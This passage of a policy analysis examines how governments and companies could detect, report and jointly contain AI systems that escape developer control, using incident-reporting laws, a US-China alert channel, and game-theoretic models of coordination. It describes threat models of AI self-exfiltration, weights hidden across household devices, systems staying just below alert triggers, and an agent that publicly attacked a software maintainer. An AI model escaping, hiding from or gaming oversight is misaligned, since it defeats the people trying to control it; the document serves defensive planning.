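The third item is the weak point for early warning because it makes a loss of control reportable only once it has injured or killed someone. An AI system could escape its developer and copy itself onto foreign servers without meeting that condition. The fourth item might cover such an escape, but only if the system had deceived its developer. This helps explain why a California official testified that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting.

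New York will allow only 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is much shorter than California's deadline, but still long for a system that can spread between countries in an afternoon. Both deadlines are more useful for helping regulators learn from incidents than for helping them contain one.

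It is also unclear how a report would reach other governments. SB 53 allows California to pass reports to the federal government but does not provide for sending them to other countries, so a foreign government would depend on the US federal government to pass on the warning.

### Ten incidents and four ways to miss one

The stress test by Gomez and colleagues is the most direct attempt so far to find out whether rules like these would catch the incidents that matter internationally. The first questions in their flowchart are whether AI was a cause of the incident and whether existing law excludes it, as it often does for military systems. Three kinds of event then lead to immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of control by the developer.

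For everything else, the assessor checks whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones and, if so, judges them together. The assessor then considers the type of harm, its severity on a five-level scale, whether containing it requires other countries' help, and whether permanent damage in one country would affect others. Finally, the assessor considers near misses.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
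|---|---|---|
| State-backed cyber-espionage that used an AI coding tool | Escalate | Met a condition for immediate escalation |
| Mass production of sexual deepfakes | Escalate | Severe when counted together |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Severe when counted together |
| Russian influence campaigns | Escalate | A pattern that crossed borders and was hard to reverse |
| Propaganda planted in AI training data | Escalate | A pattern that crossed borders and was hard to reverse |
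| Exposed database on a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer | Alert | Below the threshold for escalation |
| Alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Military targeting software | Discard | Excluded as military |
| Alleged failure to alert the authorities to a violent user | Discard | AI did not cause the violence |

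In the test's only loss-of-control case, an agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. A loss of developer control would call for immediate escalation, but nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it used, so an outsider could not tell whether the agent had strayed or followed instructions. Even a trigger designed for such cases may depend on information that only the operator has.

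Some other results depended on judgement. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached the fourth severity level in any single category, and the team escalated them by assessing many cases together. The same people designed the flowchart, chose the incidents and applied the criteria, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. Haustein and colleagues gave Annex 2 of the health regulations to officials in many countries, but nobody has yet done the same with the flowchart.

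The paper's more useful finding is that existing rules have four flaws that can cause regulators to miss incidents. The most serious for misaligned AI is that most reporting duties begin only once harm is confirmed. A developer may know that someone has stolen a model's weights but not what the thief does with them, while the victims see the harm but don't know about the theft. If the rule requires both facts, nobody has enough information to report. Gomez and colleagues argue for reporting before harm when the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the result. The health regulations already work this way for a few diseases, such as smallpox, where a state must report even one case.

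Another flaw is that the rules treat each incident separately. At the peak of the deepfake incident, users of the chatbot Grok were producing about 6,700 images an hour, but no single image would have justified an international response. EU rules for banks and other financial firms deal with this by requiring them to count computer failures with the same root cause together. A similar rule for AI agents could make dozens of minor escapes by one model reportable as a pattern.

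Some thresholds are also hard to apply. To decide whether an incident infringed laws that protect fundamental rights, a developer would need to identify all the relevant laws, work out what would breach each one, and look for signs of a breach in its own data. Few companies could do this in five days, let alone while the incident was still going on.

The last flaw is that the rules cover events, but some harms are continuous. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Such harm has no start date to report, and an alarm that sounded whenever it was present would never stop. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banks, which expect a certain amount of fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed it. The same method might detect passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand over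 their decisions to AI. But someone would first have to measure the normal level, and a few companies own most of the data.

The texts of the laws largely support the paper's criticism, with some corrections. For stolen weights, the paper quotes a definition from SB 53's whistleblower chapter that also counts property damage. The definition for reports to the state covers only death and bodily injury. The paper also presents more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, as California's threshold, but those figures define a catastrophic risk, so they do not apply to every kind of reportable incident. In Europe, the code of practice counts a model copying its own weights to an outside computer as a cybersecurity breach, which companies must report within five days. As written, that rule requires no injury, although the AI Act's definition of a serious incident still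 depends on harm.

An earlier trigger would have helped only a little in July, because only OpenAI could have recognised the loss of control, and it took too long to do so. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers usually have the early evidence but the least reason to report it. That is a good argument for making reports compulsory, but a legal duty to report would not help when a company has not noticed the incident.

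### Between companies

Companies can warn one another without waiting for a regulator. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about threats, flaws and worrying capabilities specific to advanced AI. The forum publishes little about what its members exchange, so outsiders cannot judge how well this works. The members did not include Hugging Face, any Chinese developer, or most of the organizations that the members' AI systems could harm.

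The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre that would include more organisations. It would be an information-sharing and analysis centre for AI, like those that banks and other industries already have for cyberattacks. The centre would pass warnings about AI security to the operators of critical infrastructure.

Specialists seem to want something of this kind. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what would do most to improve AI security. The respondents ranked trusted systems for sharing incidents and threats second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security testing or monitoring, and they disclose that several of the paper's recommendations could bring those companies business. Incident sharing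 is not among the services they list, so this conflict of interest probably affects its ranking less than, say, the high ranking for security testing.

The same experts gave their highest ranking to a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI. They appear to want more sharing among companies and with their own government, but to see rival states mainly as threats. That attitude would be an obstacle to a warning network that included the United States and China.

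### Agreements among several governments

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Call promises shared alerts about serious incidents, but The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Still, because the Call includes both governments and companies, warnings could reach governments more directly. If OpenAI alerted all the signatories itself, Canada would not have to wait for Washington to pass on the news.

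Singapore has proposed a voluntary pilot that would cover near misses as well as incidents. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that require anyone to report a near miss, so the pilot would fill a gap. In aviation, by contrast, international rules provide for investigations of near misses without blame. Near misses may also be the easiest AI incidents for a government to admit, since little has gone wrong and foreign governments have less reason to block the country's AI services. But the countries with the most to report can stay out of a voluntary scheme.

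National AI security institutes have had an international network since November 2024. Its founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Commission, but not China. They have mainly worked together on how to test models, including agents, in different languages and settings. This gives the institutes shared methods and staff who know one another, which would help in an emergency. But testing a model before release does not require anyone to be on call at night, and the network has no known role as an urgent alert system.

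Many governments also have little to pass on. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30%, so at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The sample does not represent the whole world, and the assessment would miss secret arrangements. Zeng Yi of Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-led the report, and most of its writers come from Chinese institutions. It calls for countries to coordinate incident reports and responses more closely, which suggests that at least some influential Chinese researchers would welcome such coordination.

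### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the most important pair of governments, have agreed to set up a channel but have not said how it will work. An earlier channel began in May 2024, when officials from the two countries met in Geneva for their first official talks on AI. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, while China sent its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch, because the Americans had brought technical experts and the Chinese had brought political and foreign policy officials. Later that year the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.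 The Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed in 2025.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. On 20 September, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the system as covering incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out American limits on chip exports. This omission probably made the proposal easier to discuss.

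The presidents accepted the idea at their summit in Washington a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House said they had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. The Chinese version uses "AI incidents" and is otherwise nearly identical. The two governments also agreed there to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If an AI incident looked like an attack, the governments might therefore communicate through military officers instead of the new channel.

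Neither government has said who would staff the channel. It may be trade officials, who have run the talks so far. China's commerce ministry said that the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent has remained the main American spokesman on the subject. If the channel stays with the treasury and the commerce ministry, they will need a duty office that is always open and technical staff who can read an incident report. A trade dispute could then interrupt the channel, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

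The trigger is equally vague. Right after the summit, Berkowitz wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. On 10 November, Bessent said that the channel was for "serious incidents" and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of the threshold, the staffing or what should happen after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

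Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, in a meeting that Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. Afterwards Trump told NBC that both sides wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The clearest result was an agreement that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Bessent described the agreement the next day, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His reported remarks did not mention the incident channel.

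By early December neither government had announced that the channel was working or that anyone had used it. It may be operating in secret, but more likely it hasn't been set up yet, since both governments have been keen to publicise their cooperation on AI. The Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow never opened, even with a far more detailed agreement. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A useful announcement there would name an office on each side and give a few examples of reportable incidents, such as a model that copies itself onto computers in the other country.

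### Why a leading state might keep quiet

Once a channel works, each government still has to decide whether to use it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the American website War on the Rocks, asks when two rivals would gain from warning each other about advanced AI. His example is an agreement to declare large training runs in advance and let the other side monitor them. He thinks that it could benefit both sides under three conditions:

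- both expect to keep developing AI;
- neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly;
- the emergency measures that a surprise might provoke would cost more than secrecy is worth.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. If a leading state believes that the first country to reach some level of AI will stay ahead permanently, it could lose that permanent lead by giving any warning that helps its rival catch up. The country behind would welcome an agreement to share warnings for the same reason.

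American officials talk about their lead as something to protect. In September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, and after the meeting Bessent said that keeping ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. This suggests that officials would think hard before revealing anything about their best systems, though it doesn't prove that Washington expects a permanent monopoly.

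A country usually reveals less to a rival by sending an incident alert than by declaring a training run, which shows how fast it is advancing. The alert mainly shows that something has gone wrong, but it could also reveal that a secret model exists, what the model can do, and which of the sender's safeguards failed. Daley adds that the recipient can store the information and analyse it later with better AI, so the sender cannot know how much it is revealing.

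The reply is that both countries lose if a system escapes everyone's control. A model that breaks into computers could do so in either country, and the country ahead probably has more to lose because it relies more on AI and networks. A Chinese expert whose views are summarised in the newsletter aisafetychina makes a version of this argument. She thinks a sweeping agreement between the two countries is unrealistic and recommends cooperation where the risks are clearly shared, including a means of communicating about AI incidents. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) likewise argues that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition.

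A simple calculation shows where the two arguments really disagree. Suppose the leading state discovers that one of its systems has escaped. Warning its rival makes sense if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *S* + *m* × *M*.

Here *p*₀ is the chance of a disaster without a warning and *p*₁ the chance with one. *L* is what the leading state would lose in the disaster, and *S* is what it would lose by revealing secrets in the warning. *M* is the value of a lasting monopoly, and *m* is how much the warning reduces the chance of getting that monopoly.

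Suppose a warning lowers the chance of a disaster from 10% to 7%, the disaster would do 100 units of harm, and the warning gives away secrets worth 1 unit. The warning then prevents 3 units of expected harm for a loss of 1, so the state should send it. If the state also hopes for a monopoly worth 200 units, and the warning makes that 2 percentage points less likely, the expected loss rises to 5 units and silence looks better. If the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, the warning prevents 30 units and the state should send it even with the monopoly at stake.

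These numbers are made up, but they show that a shared danger alone does not give the leading state enough reason to warn its rival. The leading state must also believe that the disaster would be very damaging and that its rival could do something useful with the warning. If China were no better able than the United States to stop the system, *p*₀ and *p*₁ would be the same and the warning would achieve nothing. The argument for warning is strongest when the system is already running on the rival's territory, because only the rival's agencies can lawfully shut it down.

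A leading state also has a more selfish reason to warn others. If an American AI system accidentally broke into a Chinese ministry, and China traced the attack to American servers before the US government had said anything, Chinese officials would have good reason to assume it was deliberate and might retaliate. They might not believe an early warning either, but they would be more likely to believe an explanation given before they found the evidence than one given afterward. This reason holds even if the United States expects a permanent monopoly, because a conflict could end its lead.

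Trust could still break down after the first alert. Daley describes a cycle in which a state that fears spying restricts what its rival can see, which makes the rival more suspicious. The rival then demands more access, and the fear of spying grows. In his example from 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

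A vague AI alert could start the same cycle. The recipient would want logs to verify the alert, and the sender would fear that the logs might reveal too much. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on a few facts that every alert must contain, such as the addresses the system is using, which the recipient could look for on its own networks.

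## From shared warning to separate national responses

Suppose an alert lists the addresses an escaped AI system is using, and every government receives it within minutes. Each government still has to decide what to do, and all of them may suffer if one does too little.

### Why extra states help detection but hinder containment

Economists classify public goods by how separate contributions combine. Usually they add up, as when several countries each cut their pollution. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analysed two other rules. If *n* members contribute *x*₁, *x*₂, … *x*ₙ, everyone enjoys

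- max(*x*₁, *x*₂, … *x*ₙ) of a best-shot good, and
- min(*x*₁, *x*₂, … *x*ₙ) of a weakest-link good.

A flood wall is a weakest-link good, because the water comes in over the lowest section however high the rest is.

Detection is close to a best-shot public good, as long as the state that notices a threat tells the others. The economist Scott Barrett makes this point about disease in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Infectious Disease* (2006). In his view, the main problem in the SARS outbreak was failing to report the disease, more than failing to notice it.

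Containing software that copies itself is closer to a weakest-link problem, because one surviving copy can spread again. Adding states therefore makes detection more likely but full containment less likely. If thirty states each have an independent 10% chance of noticing a threat, the chance that at least one notices it is about 96%. But if each has an independent 95% chance of containing it, the chance that all thirty succeed is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

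| Each state's chance of success | All of 5 states succeed | All of 10 succeed | All of 30 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

Real states would not fail independently. If all thirty used the same method and it worked either everywhere or nowhere, the chance of all of them succeeding would rise to 95%, but a failure would leave copies in every country. When states share weaknesses, the simple calculation therefore overstates the chance of detection and understates the chance of complete containment.

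The two goods also give states different incentives. Hirshleifer showed that people tend to supply too little of a best-shot good, since each can wait for someone else to supply it. The problem is milder with a weakest-link good, because anyone who does less than the others lowers the level for everyone, including themselves. He used this to explain why people behave unselfishly in disasters. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the prediction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* with players who contributed one after another, and the results strongly supported it.

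Most governments may therefore be tempted to leave detection to the United States or the AI companies. That matters less if someone does provide detection. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* distinguishes single-best-effort goods, which one state or a small group can provide, from weakest-link goods, which depend on the states that contribute least. For containment, governments are more likely to lack the ability than the will. A government may badly want to remove a rogue system but lack the staff, the legal powers or the cooperation of its network companies.

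### Which incidents need every state

The 21% figure applies only if one failure ruins the result for everyone, which is not the case in many incidents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 depended on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could stop them by stopping its tests. If a system depends on one company's computers, only the state where those computers are located has to succeed in stopping it. Other states have to repair the damage but do not have to find and remove a copy of the system.

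A system that has copied its own weights elsewhere is harder to stop, because it could run wherever there are suitable computers. Most buildings, and perhaps some countries, lack the computers to run a leading model, but a small model like the one in the Palisade experiment could run almost anywhere.

An incident that one government could end at first may also require action by dozens of governments within days. Gruetzemacher describes a short "self-exfiltration window", in which a capable system has escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify. If responders miss this window, the system may become entrenched in many places. He also describes swarms of less capable agents on cloud servers and consumer devices, whose numbers make them hard to eradicate.

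Barrett's analysis of disease control suggests when states should care about containment abroad. When a new disease exists in only one country and everyone else is susceptible, as with SARS, control there protects the whole world. A little more control in one country makes no difference to the others if the disease is already common everywhere. It also doesn't help countries that have vaccinated thoroughly, as the United States has against measles.

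A country that had repaired the software flaws an AI system exploits would have less to fear from a copy left running abroad, much as a vaccinated country has less to fear from measles elsewhere. The protection would be less dependable than vaccination, because a capable AI system might look for another way in, which the measles virus does not do.

Containment is also less all-or-nothing than the simple formula implies, since a copy trapped on a few slow machines may do little harm. Economists use the term "weaker-link" for goods where the smallest contributions matter most but the others still count. Removing a system permanently is more demanding. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that splits its weights among many household devices, along with a program that follows the news. The program reassembles the system when governments start to relax their restrictions, so a single overlooked hiding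 place could undo everyone's work.

### A budget for time

The delay between the start of an incident and an effective response is the sum of five parts:

total delay = detection + attribution + notice + decision + action.

If every copy of a system keeps making new copies at a steady rate, the number after time *t* is

*N* = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*),

where *N*₀ is the number at the start and *d* is the time in which it doubles. Nobody has measured *d* for an AI system spreading in the wild. With an illustrative doubling time of 12 hours, a delay of 24 hours multiplies the copies by 4, and a delay of 72 hours multiplies them by 64.

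An hour saved is worth the same wherever it comes from, so governments can look for the hours that are easiest to save. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Hours without preparation | Hours with preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 24 | 24 |
| Attribution | 24 | 6 |
| Notice | 6 | 1 |
| Decision | 12 | 1 |
| Action | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 72 | 36 |
| Copies for each one at the start | 64 | 8 |

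Preparation halves the delay here and cuts the number of copies by seven-eighths. Most of the remaining delay comes from detection, which also took most of the time in July 2026.

States could sometimes shorten the response time further by acting before attribution is complete. A network operator can block an address without knowing whose system is using it. Governments need attribution mainly to stop the system at its source and to avoid blaming the wrong country, so blocking and attribution can often happen at the same time.

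The formula breaks down when the system runs short of computers. With a doubling time of one hour, it predicts almost 17 million copies from a single one after a day, and there may be nowhere to put them. A better formula for limited space is the logistic curve,

*N* = *K* / (1 + (*K*/*N*₀ − 1) × 2^(−*t*/*d*)),

where *K* is the number of copies that the available machines can hold. The next table starts with 10 copies, allows room for 1,000, and keeps the doubling time of 12 hours.

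| Delay | Copies if space is unlimited | Copies if there is room for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 40 | 39 |
| 72 hours | 640 | 393 |
| 7 days | 163,840 | 994 |

The limit, *K*, has little effect on the number of copies on the first day but a large effect by the end of the week. It could be very large for a small model but small for a leading one, because few owners of machines that can run a leading model would leave them unguarded or fail to notice someone else using them. Once a system has filled the machines it can reach, further delay adds few copies but gives the existing ones more time to hide, steal or do damage. The number of copies is therefore only a rough guide to harm. Their location also matters, because one copy inside a power company's control room could do more damage than a hundred on rented servers.

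### Knowing that the others will act

Some protective measures are worth taking alone. A ministry that changes its stolen passwords is safer whatever other countries do. Coordination matters for costly measures that work only if others take them too, such as cutting international network links or shutting down groups of data centres.

Suppose two states are considering such a measure. If both act, they stop the system and each gains 1 unit. A state that acts alone suffers the disruption without stopping the system and loses 9. The first number in each cell is State A's result and the second is State B's.

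| | State B acts | State B waits |
|---|---|---|
| State A acts | 1, 1 | −9, 0 |
| State A waits | 0, −9 | 0, 0 |

A state with these payoffs should act only if it is at least 90% sure that the other will. Both states can know about the threat and still lack this confidence, because State A must expect State B to act, which depends on what B expects A to do, and so on. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and this continues without end.

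*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes two players who want to coordinate, but only one of them learns which situation they are in. It shows that even if a great many statements of the form "I know that you know that I know" are true, the players can behave quite differently than they would with common knowledge.

Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, retell the problem using two generals who exchange messengers. The same reasoning applies to the two states. When State A detects a threat, its computer alerts State B. B's computer automatically confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost, which happens to 1% of messages.

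1. If B receives nothing, it will assume that there is probably no threat, since threats are rare. B waits.
2. If A sends the alert but gets no confirmation, either the alert went astray (a 1% chance) or it arrived and the confirmation went astray (0.99%). The first is slightly more likely, so A thinks there is a 50.25% chance that B knows nothing and will wait. That is far too high for A to act alone, so A waits.
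3. If B receives the alert but no second message, it is slightly more likely than not that A never got B's confirmation. A would then be waiting, so B waits too.

The same argument works for every later message. Neither state ever acts, even after fifty confirmations have arrived safely.

Real officials would not reason through fifty rounds, and Morris and Shin call generals who communicate this way "exceptionally foolish". A simpler system works much better. A and B agree in advance to act on a single alert, which A sends and B does not answer. A can then be 99% sure that B has the alert, well above the 90% it needs. The states need a high shared level of confidence, which game theorists call common *p*-belief. This means that everyone believes something with probability at least *p*, believes with probability at least *p* that everyone else does, and so on. Adding confirmations destroyed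 this shared confidence because each one gave the states something new to be unsure about.

The simple system does not guarantee success. If each state expects the other to ignore the alert, both will still wait, and neither would have done better by acting alone. The states need to agree on the rule in advance, and each needs some reason to believe that the other will follow it.

A warning centre should therefore send one message to all members at once, and members should take the steps they have agreed without waiting for one another's replies. Passing the news along a chain of allies is much worse, because each government is unsure which others have received it. Separate meetings may not solve this either. *Faulty Communication* (Morris 2000) finds that coordination can still fail when more than two players meet openly in groups but never all together. If the United States spoke to China,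 and the Five Eyes and the European Union each met separately, every government could be informed without being confident about what the others knew.

Uncertain timing can cause the same failure. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, every message arrives, but it may be immediate or slightly delayed, and the generals have no synchronised clocks. Each wants to wait until the other has probably begun, so neither begins. Governments have synchronised clocks, so an alert could name an exact time for everyone to start.

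Having few options also helps. Morris and Shin imagine the generals in peacetime, trying to meet somewhere along a street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. Both prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is almost always right. Because they can choose any point on the street, each shifts slightly towards where the other might mistakenly go, and the only stable habit is to meet at the same point whatever the weather. States do not need to match each other's measures so exactly, but the example is a good reason to agree on three or four fixed levels of response instead of a sliding scale.

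### When everyone relies on the same alarm

A public alarm solves part of this problem, because each government knows that the others have heard it. For the same reason, a mistaken alarm can do a great deal of damage. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, model people who want to respond correctly to the facts but also want to do roughly what everyone else does. Applied to governments, each has a private estimate *x* of how serious a threat is and a public estimate *y* that all of them share. Its best response is

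(*αy* + *β*(1 − *r*)*x*) / (*α* + *β*(1 − *r*)).

Here *α* and *β* are the precision of the public and private estimates, and *r*, between 0 and 1, is how much the government cares about matching the others. If *r* is 0, the government weights the two estimates by their precision. If they are equally precise and *r* is 0.8, it gives the public estimate a weight of 83%, because that estimate is also the best guide to what the others will do.

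The extra weight can make a weak alarm worse than none. With *r* still at 0.8, private estimates with a precision of 10 and no public alarm, the responses have an average squared error of 0.10. A public alarm with a precision of only 1 raises the error to about 0.16, because governments give too little weight to their better private evidence. If the alarm is as precise as the private estimates, the error falls to about 0.07.

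The model overstates the harm of weak alarms, because in it people gain from matching one another only at someone else's expense, whereas states that contain an AI system together achieve something they could not achieve separately. Better public information also always helps people who have no private information, and many small countries would be in that position. The danger is greater for states with good intelligence services or AI companies of their own, which might disregard what they know because an official body has made an announcement.

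Something similar may have happened in February 2026, when an American think tank relied partly on the CTBTO's incomplete first statement about the alleged Chinese test.

The usual remedy is to wait for better information. Morris and Shin mention that Australia changed from monthly to quarterly trade figures because errors in the monthly ones were unsettling financial markets. If an AI threat were doubling every 12 hours, a warning centre would probably have to send early, unconfirmed estimates and recommend only cheap, reversible measures until it knew more.

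### What a state could switch off

A government has several ways to stop or slow an AI system, and companies would have to carry out most of them.

| Measure | Who carries it out | What they need to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a model | Its developer or inference provider | Which model is responsible | Does not affect copies elsewhere |
| Cancel credentials | The services that issued them | Which passwords and keys the system has | It may have others |
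| Cut off computing power | Cloud companies and data centres | Where the copies are running | Private and household machines are hard to reach |
| Isolate networks | Network operators | Which connections the system uses | Disrupts other users, and copies inside keep running |
| Switch off electricity | Grid operators | Which area to cut off | Endangers people who depend on power |

Gruetzemacher's mildest class of measures affects at most one data centre. He expects few incidents to fall just above that level, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread well beyond it. A government could therefore go quite suddenly from facing a local problem to needing foreign help.

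The measures also have to stay in place until the system is removed. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops a system from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes it. If people restore the networks after containment but before neutralisation, the system can operate much as it did before. When each state decides separately, the first to reconnect could let the system return to its neighbours. A country that stayed offline while its competitors went back to work would face economic pressure to reconnect early. States would need to agree on how to end a shutdown as well as how to begin one.

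### How ready governments and companies are

Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that AI companies' published safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalating a risk. They write that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough against an AI system, and that containment could fail if the system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. They recommend that developers write clear escalation procedures, practise them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

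The American government has also had gaps in its preparedness. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) noted that the National Preparedness Report did not mention risks from AI. It described a fictional emergency in which a company used AI to speed up its own research until nobody could control the result. Some employees saw the danger but did not know which officials to contact. The paper recommended a hotline staffed by specialists, an emergency unit, triggers for activating response plans, regular drills, and a clearer division of work among agencies. It predates the incidents of 2026, so it is better evidence of what a government needs than of what the American government has now.

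China has added AI to its general emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from September 2025 sort incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and four severity levels. The guidelines follow the four phases China uses for other emergencies: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

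In principle, this gives Chinese officials a familiar procedure. However, Zhang and colleagues consider preparation for catastrophic risks underdeveloped and note that existing rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. A trigger shared with China would also have to match China's four severity levels with other scales, such as IST's five.

The fastest known response happens inside a company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the company's stronger safeguards to the Hugging Face intrusion and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI staff must halt a process if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a security alert about it is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI later reported, in *Managing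 frontier AI risk* (November 2026), that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

Deciding to stop and then doing so could then take about 31 minutes in total. On 19 July, OpenAI needed about five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping its tests. The 30-minute rule probably matters more than the 35-second switch, because it makes stopping the default when people are unsure. But both apply only after an alert and only to processes that OpenAI controls, so they would not stop a copy on a server in another country.

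To use such a switch, a government would have to know whom to call, persuade or compel the company to act, and supply enough evidence to identify the right model. A state with no large AI company would depend on a foreign company, or that company's government, to use the switch.

### Preparing without a central command

Each state could keep control of its own response and still make many decisions before an emergency. The simplest step is to agree on triggers. Governments might decide, for example, that confirmed copying of a leading model onto computers in two countries calls for the second of four levels of response. Agreed triggers would speed up decisions and help each state predict what the others will do. But a clever AI system could learn the triggers and stay just below them, so states might share the exact thresholds only with one another and leave officials free to act before a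 threshold is reached.

A trigger does little if nobody can carry out the response. In a rehearsal, a government might discover that closing a data centre requires a judge who is unavailable at night, or that the duty officer's number is out of date. Joint rehearsals also help with the problem of the two states, because a government that has watched its partners shut down a test system within an hour has a reason to believe they will do it again. But rehearsals cannot show whether a government would accept real losses, and partners may behave better when they know others are watching.

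Mutual aid does more for the weakest members. If thirty states each have a 95% chance of success, and any state that fails gets a second attempt with outside help and the same chance, each state's chance rises to 99.75%. The chance that all thirty succeed rises from 21% to about 93%. This assumes the second attempt is independent of the first and comes soon enough, but the improvement is large even if the real figures are less favourable.

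Rich states would have a selfish reason to pay for the help. Barrett argues that when controlling a disease abroad protects everyone, some countries can gain by financing that control in others. In the 1990s seven South American countries agreed to limit the insects that carry Chagas disease across their borders. He cites estimated financial returns of 30% for Brazil and more than 64% for Argentina. That programme had a decade to work, but help against an AI system would have to arrive within hours. The specialists would therefore need advance permission to enter foreign networks, and some governments would suspect them of spying.

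States could also share the losses from acting. Morris and Shin found that coordination becomes much easier if both players suffer when only one of them acts. In the earlier example, suppose a state that waited had to bear half of the 9 units that the other lost by acting alone. Each state would then act if it thought the other was at least 45% likely to act, instead of 90%. A compensation fund could have a similar effect, and it would also address South Africa's complaint after Omicron. States must still believe that the threat is probably real and that the fund will pay.

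Standing consent would save the most time. Each state would program its own systems to take a few narrow measures when an alarm arrived, such as blocking the listed addresses for 24 hours or cancelling the listed credentials. The decision would then take seconds, and each member could be fairly sure that the others were acting. In a game-theory model of pandemics, Heijmans and Moura found that delegation by nations on well-chosen terms can help avoid an outbreak. States might, for instance, make their consent take effect only after a certain number of others had consented, so that no state would have to go first.

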